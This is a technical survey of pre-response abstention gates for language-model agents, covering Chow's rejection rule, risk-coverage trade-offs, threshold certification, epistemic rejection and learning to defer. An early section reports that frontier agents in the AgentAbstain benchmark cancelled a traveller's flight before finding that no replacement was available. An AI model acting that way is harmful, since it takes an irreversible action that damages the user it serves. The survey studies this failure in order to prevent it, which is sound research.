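# Pre-response abstention gates for language model agents and their failure under distribution shift

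## What a pre-response gate is and what it has to decide

A pre-response abstention gate is a separate component that reads a query before a language model generates any text and decides whether the model may answer. To abstain is to withhold an answer or an action, whether by declining, asking a clarifying question, or passing the case to a person or another model. Researchers were studying classifiers with this option by 1970. It matters more now that language models run as agents, which call software tools to book travel, pay invoices or delete files. An agent that wrongly goes ahead can do damage that a corrected answer can't repair.

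### One query, three places to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that an agent should sometimes leave undone, includes a traveller's request that a booking agent cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The gate receives the request before the model does. If the gate lets it through, the model reads it and generates a response that includes tool calls. One tool looks up free seats, which changes nothing, while another cancels the reservation. The tools return their results to the model, which may call more tools before writing the traveller a message.

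The system could stop before generation, when the gate has only the request and perhaps a list of the tools. It could stop during generation, for instance after the seat search comes back empty and before the cancellation goes out. Or it could stop afterwards, when a post-answer check uses the query and the finished message to decide whether to release the message. In a chatbot, stopping this late only wastes some computation. It is worse for the traveller, because withholding the message does not restore a cancelled seat. Liu and colleagues observed frontier models cancelling the flight, finding no suitable alternative and only then reporting that the rebooking had failed.

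*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that errors in agents compound because each step builds on the previous step's assumptions, and that an agent that proceeds on a guess usually leaves no record of having guessed. It proposes a check before every tool call, so that the agent can abstain during the run.

A gate at the start has to decide with less information. For example, it cannot tell whether a window seat is free before the agent has looked. In 166 of the 263 task pairs in *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop is visible in the request or the tool list, and in the other 97 it appears only once the agent has begun to use its tools. Text generation without tools has a milder form of the same problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt often gives little indication of which line of reasoning the model will take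 or where it will go wrong. How much waiting helps depends on the task. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used the internal activations of small agents to predict whether an episode would end in failure. In one simulated web shop, the prediction was poor at the first round of interaction (0.591, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) and good by the third (0.896). In a crafting game with a different model, it was already 0.86 at the first round.

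### Why a separate component

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, classify such systems by the flow of information between the predictor h, which produces answers, and the rejector r, which turns cases away. A gate is closest to their "separated" design, in which the rejector acts as a filter on the input x:

m(x) = ∅ if r(x) ≤ 0, and h(x) otherwise,

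where ∅ stands for abstention. A post-answer check is a "dependent" rejector, r(x, h), since it needs the predictor's output. A model that declines by itself, by writing "I don't know", is an "integrated" one: the same weights produce the answers and the refusals, and training that changes one is liable to change the other.

A gate can save money by refusing a query before the agent starts work. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) computes its score in a single pass over the query, without generating an answer, and cites an estimate that agent workflows cost 5 to 25 times as much per query as a simple prompt. Fitting a gate can also be quick. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) fitted its gate in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, though only after about 160 hours of graphics-processor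 time, most of it spent collecting the activations used for fitting. Because a gate decides before any tool has run, a refusal has no side effects. An operator can also add a gate to an existing model, or make the gate stricter, without retraining the model.

Hendrickx and colleagues note, however, that a fully separated rejector often performs worse because it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. In practice it mostly does "novelty rejection", turning away inputs unlike the training data, and does little "ambiguity rejection", turning away familiar-looking inputs on which the predictor is unreliable. Some gates for agents do only novelty rejection. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats deciding whether a request falls within an agent's scope as out-of-distribution detection. But many gates for language models use the model's internal activations on the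 query. These gates are still separate components with separate thresholds, but the activations give them some evidence about the model, so the objection applies less strongly to them.

### Answerability and expected correctness

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the query, the model or human values. It gives each category a function with values between 0 and 1. The function a(x) measures how answerable the query x is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its response y, and h measures alignment with human values, with one version for the query alone and another for the query and response together. The system abstains fully if any function returns 0 and answers fully if all return 1. For all other cases, the designer chooses a rule for combining the values.

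In this framework, a gate cannot compute c(x, y) because it runs before the response y exists. It can estimate a(x) and screen the query for harmful requests, but in place of c(x, y) it needs a forecast of how well the model would do if allowed to try. Leaving aside refusals based on values, which raise their own problems, a gate therefore has to estimate two different things, a(x) and the model's likely performance.

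Answerability is whether the question has an answer that the available information supports, whichever model is asked. Expected correctness is the probability that this particular model will answer this particular query correctly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, write the latter as

s(π, q) = E[1(a = y*)], with a drawn from π(· | q),

where q is the question, y* the right answer and π the model together with its way of sampling answers. They estimate it by letting the model answer the same question 5 or 50 times and counting. The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, and described this as a question about the model itself, since different models can answer different questions.

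A model's expected correctness also differs from a problem's difficulty for people. On competition problems for which student results exist, Lugoloobi and colleagues could estimate the difficulty for students from a model's activations with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Expected correctness depends on inference settings as well as the weights. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased its success on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 86.6% to 92.0%.

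Crossing the two quantities gives three kinds of query:

- **Correct-answerable:** "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", put to a model that replies with the United Kingdom.
- **Wrong-answerable:** "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?", put to a model that has seen too little about the German director and makes something up.
- **Unanswerable:** "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", put to any model.

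There is reason to separate answerable questions the model gets wrong from unanswerable ones, even though it will not produce a correct answer to either. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) used questions from the SelfAware benchmark to compare the confidence of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, in its answers with a separate answerability score read from its activations. In standardised units, average confidence was 0.77 for answerable questions the model got right, −0.23 for those it got wrong and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so confidence picked out the successes but hardly distinguished the two kinds of failure. The answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, which separated the unanswerable questions from the rest. That separation is partly due to the benchmark, whose unanswerable questions also use different words, and a classifier that saw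 only the vocabulary did nearly as well. Still, the two scores clearly measure different things, and the two kinds of failure call for different responses, because a stronger model may know what Schlingensief did for a living but none can look up what will happen in 2050.

The literature does not distinguish between queries that are answerable and queries that a model answers correctly. Chen and colleagues call a query answerable when the model gets it right by always choosing its most probable next token. This defines correctness for one model, so a good result under it is no evidence that a gate can detect a false premise or a missing quantity.

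### Grounds of unanswerability

A ground of unanswerability is the reason a question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) groups 20 datasets under six such grounds, which it describes as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The table follows this grouping but separates a missing passage from a missing quantity and adds conflicting evidence, a ground taken from *AgentAbstain*.

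| Ground | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quantity | A dog's prescription is 5 mg per kg; how much should she get? | The dog's weight |
| Missing passage | How many stamps did the USSR produce in 1938, given an article without the figure? | Another document |
| Unclear intent | "Give Sarah a bonus" | Which Sarah, how much and why |
| Conflicting evidence | A file is labelled 2024 and the registry lists 2025 | A ruling on which record counts |
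| Out-of-date knowledge | Who won an election held after the model's training? | A current source |
| False premise | Why did Marie Curie refuse her second Nobel Prize? | Nothing; she accepted it |
| Unknowable future | The fastest transport in 2050 | Nothing available now |
| Subjective question | Which city is the most beautiful? | Nothing; it depends on who is asked |

The last column matters most for what happens after the gate closes. Kirichenko and colleagues separate questions with an underspecified context, which become answerable once someone supplies the missing detail, from questions with an unknown answer, which no added detail can make answerable. In the first case, the system can usefully abstain by asking the user a question or running a search. In the second, it should say that the answer is unknown, because asking for more detail would waste the user's time. A gate's yes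 or no does not indicate which of these responses is appropriate.

Questions about out-of-date knowledge are hard to classify under this scheme. *AbstentionBench* counts such a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the most recent training cutoff among the models it tests, but the same question becomes answerable when the model has a search tool. Answerability is therefore independent of the model but depends on the available information, and an agent that can fetch information must partly guess what will be available.

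### How to tell whether a gate works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. To build the simplest kind, one averages the hidden states of questions the model got right and, separately, those of questions it got wrong. The probe then scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the second average to the first. The gate lets the model answer if the score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise.

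AUROC measures how well a gate's score ranks cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, such as an answerable question, scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A gate with a high AUROC can still make bad decisions if its threshold is in the wrong place. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports decision accuracy, the share of right decisions after the threshold is applied, separately from AUROC.

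Coverage is the share of queries that the gate lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those. For example, a gate might receive 1,000 queries, 700 of them answerable, and let 600 through. If the model answers 510 of those correctly, gets 60 wrong and invents answers to 30 unanswerable ones, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 90 out of 600, or 15%. The gate has also blocked 130 answerable queries. The over-abstention score that Wen and colleagues describe counts all 130 against the gate, including any that the model would have got wrong, so it can underrate a gate built to predict expected correctness.

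All these figures hold for the data on which someone measured them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a gate was fitted and the data it meets in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three forms, which carry over to gates if x is the query and y the right decision about it:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of queries changes and the right decision for each stays the same. A gate fitted on trivia starts to receive travel requests.
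- **Prior probability shift**, or label shift: the proportion of unanswerable queries changes, while queries of each kind look as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** the right decision for the same query changes.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the same groups of cases recur in new proportions. Label shift alone can make a threshold unsuitable. Luo and colleagues set theirs at the median score, which works because exactly half of their test questions are unanswerable. If only a tenth were, the same rule would still block half of all queries, and at least 80% of the blocked queries would be answerable. Concept shift affects the two targets differently. When a developer replaces the model with a better one, the right decision changes for a gate that predicts correctness but not for one that predicts answerability, since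 a question that depends on a dog's unstated weight is still unanswerable.

A gate that always abstains lets no errors through under any shift, but it is useless. Several benchmarks in the survey by Wen and colleagues would still give it a perfect score, because they contain only questions on which the model should abstain. Any result about abstention therefore needs a control set of answerable queries, preferably worded much like the unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues build some of theirs by pairing a complete mathematics problem with a copy that omits the facts needed to solve it. Liu and colleagues pair every task that an agent should refuse with a nearly identical one that it should carry out, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

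An experiment by Wagner shows how misleading a result can be without controls. When told to point out any false assumption in a question, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of 120 questions that contained one, but also to 57% of 120 questions that did not. When a probe on the hidden state selected which questions received the instruction, the model objected to 42% of the questions with a false assumption and 14% of those without. Selecting the same share of questions at random gave 26% and 20%.

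## The theory of rejection and the trade-off between coverage and error

A gate produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the model may answer. C. K. Chow solved the idealised version of this problem for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The solution assumes that each query's chance of success is known exactly. Most of the difficulties in this section arise because real gates don't have that information.

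### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the expected correctness of the model on query x. If the gate lets the model answer, the expected cost is

p(x) · 0 + (1 − p(x)) · 1 = 1 − p(x).

If it abstains, the cost is c. Answering is therefore worthwhile when 1 − p(x) ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule: answer only when

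p(x) ≥ 1 − c.

At exact equality, the two choices have the same expected loss. The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each query, so it also achieves the lowest total expected loss of any gate with the same information.

Only the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error matters. If wrongly cancelling a flight does fifty times as much harm as asking the traveller one more question, c is 0.02 and the agent should go ahead only if it has at least a 98% chance of being right. Combes and Ferrie (2018), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, point out that if abstaining carries no penalty, abstaining on everything is optimal. A designer therefore has to penalise abstention to get a useful gate.

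Much of the literature, including *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021), assumes that c is below 0.5. With two possible labels, the better guess is right at least half the time, so a higher c would never lead to a refusal. A language model writing free text can have a success probability close to zero, so a threshold below one half still makes sense there.

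Under Chow's rule, answerability affects the decision only through expected correctness, p(x). If any attempt to answer an unanswerable query counts as an error, that query has p(x) = 0, and the gate refuses it for every c below 1. The rule assumes that every abstention carries the same penalty c. If a clarifying question carries a smaller penalty than a flat refusal, c depends on the query, and the same derivation says to answer when p(x) ≥ 1 − c(x). A gate would then need to identify why a query is unanswerable as well as estimate the chance of success.

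### A worked example

For example, if c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. In a set of 1,000 queries, the model might have a success probability of 0.95 on each of 500, 0.75 on each of 300 and 0.2 on each of 200. Chow's rule admits the first two groups, with 25 and 75 expected errors. Refusing the other 200 queries adds 200 × 0.3 = 60, for a total expected loss of 25 + 75 + 60 = 160.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
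|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined | 300 |
| First | 0.5 | 25 | 5% | 175 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 100 | 12.5% | 160 |
| All three | 1.0 | 260 | 26% | 260 |

Answering a query from the second group adds 0.25 expected errors but avoids an abstention penalty of 0.3, so it lowers the expected loss by 0.05. Answering one from the third group adds 0.8 expected errors and avoids the same penalty, so it raises the expected loss by 0.5. The gate that answers the first two groups therefore has the lowest total loss, even though its selective risk is more than twice that of the gate that answers only the first group. The error rate among answered queries is not enough to identify the best gate. If the abstention penalty fell to c = 0.2, answering only the first group would be better, with a total loss of 125 compared with 140 for answering the first two.

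### The risk-coverage curve

The last three rows of the table are points on a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off. To draw the curve from n labelled examples, one sorts them from most to least certain and, for each i, plots the error rate among the first i against a coverage of i/n. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

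*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports error rates at different levels of coverage for two language models, Qwen and Jais, measuring confidence by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. On the English questions, Qwen's error rate was 43.9% when it answered everything, 38.6% when it answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about, 21.7% at 40% coverage and 9.8% at 20%. Jais's error rate was 63.1% at full coverage and 44.8% at 20%. Abstaining helped Jais much less because its confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right.

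Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model's accuracy-coverage curve with that of an oracle that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the oracle makes no errors up to a coverage of a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. For Qwen in English, a is 0.561. At 40% coverage, the oracle would make no errors, while Qwen's actual error rate was 21.7%. At 80% coverage, the oracle's error rate would be 29.9%, compared with Qwen's actual 38.6%.

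No gate should be expected to reach the oracle's curve. In the worked example, a is 0.74, so the oracle's selective risk at 80% coverage is 7.5%. The gate's is 12.5%, even with the exact success probability of every query, because the model succeeds on three in four queries of the second kind and the gate cannot identify which ones.

### Three ways to state the goal

Operators often find c hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a driver, where there is no obvious value for c. An operator can instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

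Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these two problems and Chow's have optimal solutions of the same form. Write r(x) = 1 − p(x) for the probability of error. The gate

- answers if r(x) < α,
- answers with probability ν if r(x) = α,
- abstains if r(x) > α.

This follows from a swapping argument. Suppose a gate admits one query and refuses an equally common one with a lower probability of error. Swapping the two reduces errors without changing coverage, so the gate was not optimal. Every optimal gate therefore admits queries in order of r(x), and the three goals differ only in where the gate stops admitting them.

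In the worked example, if selective risk is capped at 10%, the gate can admit the whole first group and about 167 of the 300 queries in the second, for a coverage of 67%. If coverage must be at least 90%, the gate has to admit the first two groups and half of the third, for a selective risk of 20%. It has to pick at random within a group because all the queries in a group have the same probability of error. With finely graded scores, ties are rare and the random choice has little effect.

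The goals still behave differently in use. Under the 10% cap, the gate admits queries that each have a 25% chance of error, because the first group's 5% brings the average down. This may be acceptable for trivia, but it is less so for an agent that deletes files, where the operator probably cares about each action and should set a cost instead. With a cost, α equals c, so the threshold also stays the same when the mix of queries changes, as long as the probabilities remain right. Under the other two goals, α depends on the mix, and the operator has to recompute it.

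The gate doesn't need exact probabilities for any of the three goals. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it never ranks a riskier query as safer, and they show that such a score is enough with the right threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues make a related observation about Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

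### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice the gate applies the rule to an estimate of p(x). A wrong estimate does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as p(x). Otherwise it raises the expected loss on that query by |p(x) − (1 − c)|, the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Suppose the gate in the worked example underrates the second group at 0.65. It then refuses 300 queries it should have admitted, which adds 0.05 each and raises the total from 160 to 175. If it instead overrates the third group at 0.8, it admits 200 queries it should have refused. Their true probability is far below the threshold, so each adds 0.5 and the total rises from 160 to 260.

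Language models can state high confidence in answers that are often wrong. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to state its confidence along with its answers to 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, sampling ten answers to each. The model was right 25% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.972. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it was right 43% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.956. In both cases, a gate that released answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 would release at least 85% of them.

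The second result is less bad than it looks, because the AUROC was 0.877: the model's confidence was mostly in the right order and only its scale was wrong. A scale is easy to repair. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows a model its own candidate answer and asks whether it is true. It takes the difference z between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", and converts it into a probability

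p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)),

where α and β come from 500 questions with known outcomes (this α is a slope, unrelated to the threshold above). The system shows the answer only if p̂ exceeds the threshold.

If α is positive, this conversion changes the scores but not their order. It can correct a misplaced threshold, but Rabanser and Papernot show that order-preserving recalibration does not change the risk-coverage curve, because the gate admits the same queries at each level of coverage. They compared several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that barely affects the order, made the probabilities more accurate but left the distance to the oracle largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reordered the predictions and reduced that distance the most.

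A perfectly calibrated score can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a gate cannot distinguish the second group from the third and gives all 500 queries a score of 0.53, their average success rate. It then refuses them all, for a loss of 175. Recalibration cannot bring the loss back down to 160, because the gate lacks the information that separates the two groups.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class of data. A language model's gate could similarly use separate thresholds for, say, arithmetic and trivia, to correct for overconfidence in one of them. Doing so helps only if the gate can recognise the type of query, and each threshold needs its own labelled examples.

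### What a check gains from seeing the answer

A post-answer check can base its decision on p(x, y), the probability that answer y to query x is correct. The lowest expected costs that the two components can achieve are

gate: E[min(c, 1 − p(x))]

check: E[min(c, 1 − p(x, y))].

The minimum expected loss with a check is never higher than with a gate, since the check could always ignore the answer and copy the gate's decision. It is lower when answers to the same kind of query fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the check can use the model's answers to the second group to identify 200 with a 0.95 chance of being right and 100 with a chance of only 0.35. (The average is still 0.75.) The check releases the 200 and withholds the 100, for a loss of 10 from expected errors and 30 from withheld answers. This reduces the group's loss from 75 under the gate to 40, and the total from 160 to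 125.

This comparison uses the same c for both components and leaves out the computation needed to generate answers. In the example, the model generates 800 answers with the gate and 1,000 with the check. The check saves 35 in decision costs but requires 200 more generations, so it is worth having only if one generation counts for less than 0.175 of an error. Scoring an answer adds little time. Ni and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds for their scorer and 372 milliseconds for the model's response. For an agent, what its tools have done before the check may matter more than the extra generations. A designer can also use both components. A gate that refuses the third group, followed by a check on the remaining 800 answers, gives the same total of 125 with no extra generations.

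The check's advantage in information comes from randomness in the answer. If the model is deterministic, always choosing its most probable next token, the query fixes the answer. A gate with access to the model and unlimited computing power could then work out y and would gain nothing from seeing it. But a gate that does this is running the model, which defeats its purpose. The length of two numbers gives some idea of how likely a model is to multiply them correctly, but finding out whether it gets a particular pair right generally requires carrying out its computation. Fully separate rejectors seldom do ambiguity rejection, and Hendrickx and colleagues think this is probably because they would have to replicate the predictor's behaviour without access to it. Training such a rejector is a separate problem.

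Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated confidence before and after answering. The sampling temperature was zero, the setting for deterministic output, so any gain from seeing the answer should come from the computation that produced it. Across factual, logical and mathematical questions, confidence stated after answering was mostly better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though usually by a modest amount. The gains were largest in mathematics, where answers take the most intermediate work. On logic problems, however, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked their answers better beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.73. This does not contradict the theory, which limits the best possible use of the information, because a model's stated confidence can fall short of that limit.

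Some of the information available after a model answers is already present before it answers. Kale trained one probe to estimate correctness from hidden states after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce those estimates from hidden states before the answer. The second predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration without generating anything. It cannot recover everything that computing the answer reveals, but a gate's shortfall evidently results partly from how it is trained.

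### Certifying a threshold

Once a gate has a score, its operator can measure the error rate on held-out queries, which are labelled queries not used to fit the gate. A low measured rate may be luck. If the gate lets through ten held-out queries and the model answers all ten correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns such a count into a guarantee. Fix the threshold in advance, and suppose that the gate admits n held-out queries, of which the model gets k wrong. The upper bound b on the selective risk, at confidence 1 − δ, is the solution of

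Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For n = 59 and δ = 0.05, this gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) = 0.0495, so 59 error-free answers are enough to certify an error rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. If one answer is wrong, 93 are needed. Certifying an error rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 error-free answers.

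These numbers count only queries that the gate admits. At 20% coverage, an operator needs about 295 labelled queries to obtain 59 admitted ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, is a looser approximation of the exact bound. After 59 answers without an error, it gives an upper limit of 16% on the error rate, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 600 error-free answers.

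An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best needs a stricter test, because one of them may look good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv repeatedly halve the range of candidates, which takes about log₂ m steps for m labelled examples, and divide δ by the number of steps. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, tests 100 candidate thresholds and assigns each δ/100. With the exact bound, dividing δ by 100 is alone enough to raise the requirement from 59 error-free answers to 149. The paper also includes a simpler method, which takes the most permissive threshold whose measured error rate meets the target, but states that this carries no guarantee.

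*COIN* (2025) and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) both apply the exact bound to question answering by language models, the second as a baseline. The second paper also records how often no threshold qualifies. This can happen because certification does not improve the score. A model like Jais, which is wrong on 45% of its most confident fifth of answers, will probably have no useful threshold at a 5% error target.

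With a good score, the method can certify a low error rate while the network still answers most inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 held-out images to set thresholds for a network that classified small photographs with 93.5% accuracy. They certified an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. On a separate test set, the network answered 78.6% of the time, with a measured error rate of 0.92%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they certified that the correct label would be missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

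All of this assumes that the held-out queries and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Fifty-nine questions about one document are weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the model may get them all right for the same reason. The model and the mix of queries must also stay the same. If the first group in the worked example shrank from 500 to 300 and the second grew from 300 to 500, selective risk would rise from 12.5% to 17.5% even if each query's success probability stayed the same. How much of a guarantee still holds after a shift depends on the kind of shift. Even without a shift, the certificate covers only the average over admitted queries, not any particular query or topic.

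### Refusing because the learner is ignorant

Chow's rule treats all sources of error alike. A model may fail because the outcome is inherently unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it was trained on too little data (epistemic uncertainty). *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a predictor that abstains only because of epistemic uncertainty.

They replace the expected loss with expected regret: how much worse the learned predictor does than an ideal one that has the same input and knows the true distribution. With training data D, total uncertainty T splits into an aleatoric part A and an epistemic part E:

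T(x, D) = A(x, D) + E(x, D).

The epistemic predictor abstains when E(x, D) exceeds a chosen cost. When every error costs 1, as above, the two quantities are

T = 1 − max over y of p(y | x, D)

E = E_θ[max over y of p(y | x, θ)] − max over y of p(y | x, D),

where θ ranges over the hypotheses that the data leave open, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a learner faces two questions, each with two possible answers that it considers equally likely. The first is how a fair coin will land. Every hypothesis gives each side a probability of 0.5, so T is 0.5, and E is zero because no learner could do better. For the second question, one hypothesis gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, another gives the second answer 0.9, and the learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely. T is again 0.5, but E is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because a learner with enough data would usually be right. With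 a cost of 0.3, Chow's rule abstains on both questions and the epistemic rule abstains only on the second.

The right rule for a gate depends on what happens after it abstains. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, total uncertainty is the right quantity, since a guess about a coin flip can be wrong however much the model knows. If the gate passes refused queries to a stronger model, epistemic uncertainty is closer to the right quantity, because it indicates where more knowledge would help.

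Used alone, however, the epistemic rule would be a poor detector of unanswerable questions. No predictor can name the fastest transport of 2050, so a model that guesses has little regret and the rule may allow the guess. The same applies to a question about the dose for a dog of unknown weight, because the ideal predictor receives the same incomplete query. But if "unanswerable" is one of the permitted answers, the ideal predictor would give it, and a model that guessed would have high regret.

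Franc and Paplham tested the idea on simulated data, fitting cubic curves to noisy points in 3,000 trials for each size of training set. At every size, the epistemic predictor had the lowest regret, averaged over all levels of coverage. This was expected, because it is designed to minimise regret. With few training points, it was nearly identical to a predictor using total uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total. The two diverged as the training set grew and the remaining uncertainty came mostly from noise. In this simple setting, E has an exact formula. For a large neural network, nobody can compute the average over all the hypotheses that fit the training data, so a gate would have to rely on approximations that these experiments did not test.

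## What learning to defer proves about a separate gate

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. This poorly describes a gate that passes refused queries to a person or a stronger model, since either can also be wrong. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, includes the errors of this second party, called the expert, in the loss. The expert may be a radiologist or a larger network.

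### The deferral loss

A predictor h and an expert can each answer a query x, and a rejector r decides which of them does. As before, r(x) > 0 lets the predictor answer. The rejector reads only x, so it is formally a pre-response gate. If y is the right answer, m the expert's answer and f a fee for consulting the expert, the deferral loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) > 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + f) · 1{r(x) ≤ 0} ],

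where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that replacing the expert's term with a constant c gives back ordinary abstention.

Let e(x) be the probability that the expert is right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p(x) and deferring one of 1 − e(x) + f, so the best rule is to defer when

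e(x) − p(x) > f.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two fixed classifiers. If the expert never errs, the deferral rule reduces to Chow's rule with c = f.

In practice p(x) and e(x) are unknown, so the rejector has to learn from examples. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that lower a loss, but the deferral loss counts errors. A slight change in r(x) usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and gives the training algorithm no direction for the next adjustment. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss.

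### The Mozannar-Sontag surrogate

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. For a problem with K labels, the network produces K + 1 scores, the last of them for deferring. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write s_y for the share of label y and s_⊥ for the share of deferral. The loss on one training example is

−log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x).

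If the expert got the example wrong, only the first term remains, which is the usual cross-entropy loss and rewards a larger share for the right label. If the expert got it right, the second term also rewards a larger share for deferral, so the right label and deferral compete for share.

To find where the competition settles, average the loss over everything that could happen on a query x. Let η_y be the probability that y is the right label. The average is

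−Σ_y η_y log s_y − e log s_⊥.

The weights η_y sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + e. A sum of this kind is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

s_y = η_y / (1 + e), s_⊥ = e / (1 + e).

The shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when e is at least as large as the highest η_y, which is the best rule when the fee is zero. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the labels' shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 and deferral's is 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert is right half the time, the first label's share is 0.40 and deferral's is 0.33, so the predictor answers.

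A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. Real networks can represent only some functions, so Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, also consider realizable H-consistency. This requires that if some function in the chosen class H has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within H finds such a function. The Mozannar-Sontag loss is not realizable H-consistent, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong construct losses that are both realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent.

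### Training the gate after the model

Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and rejector together. If the network could represent any function, this would make no difference to the predictor, because the best predictor always picks the most probable label. Joint training helps when capacity or data is limited. In their illustration, the predictor can only draw a straight boundary, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A predictor trained alone on both groups fits neither, but with joint training the rejector can send the larger group to the expert, so the predictor only has to fit the smaller one.

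In 200 simulated problems of this type, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points of accuracy (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). This gain required a modified loss that drops the label term on cases the expert gets right. With the original loss, joint training only matched separate training. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate one 62.3%. The gap was much smaller on tweets labelled for hate speech, where the joint system reached 92.9% and the separate one 92.4% with one of the simulated experts.

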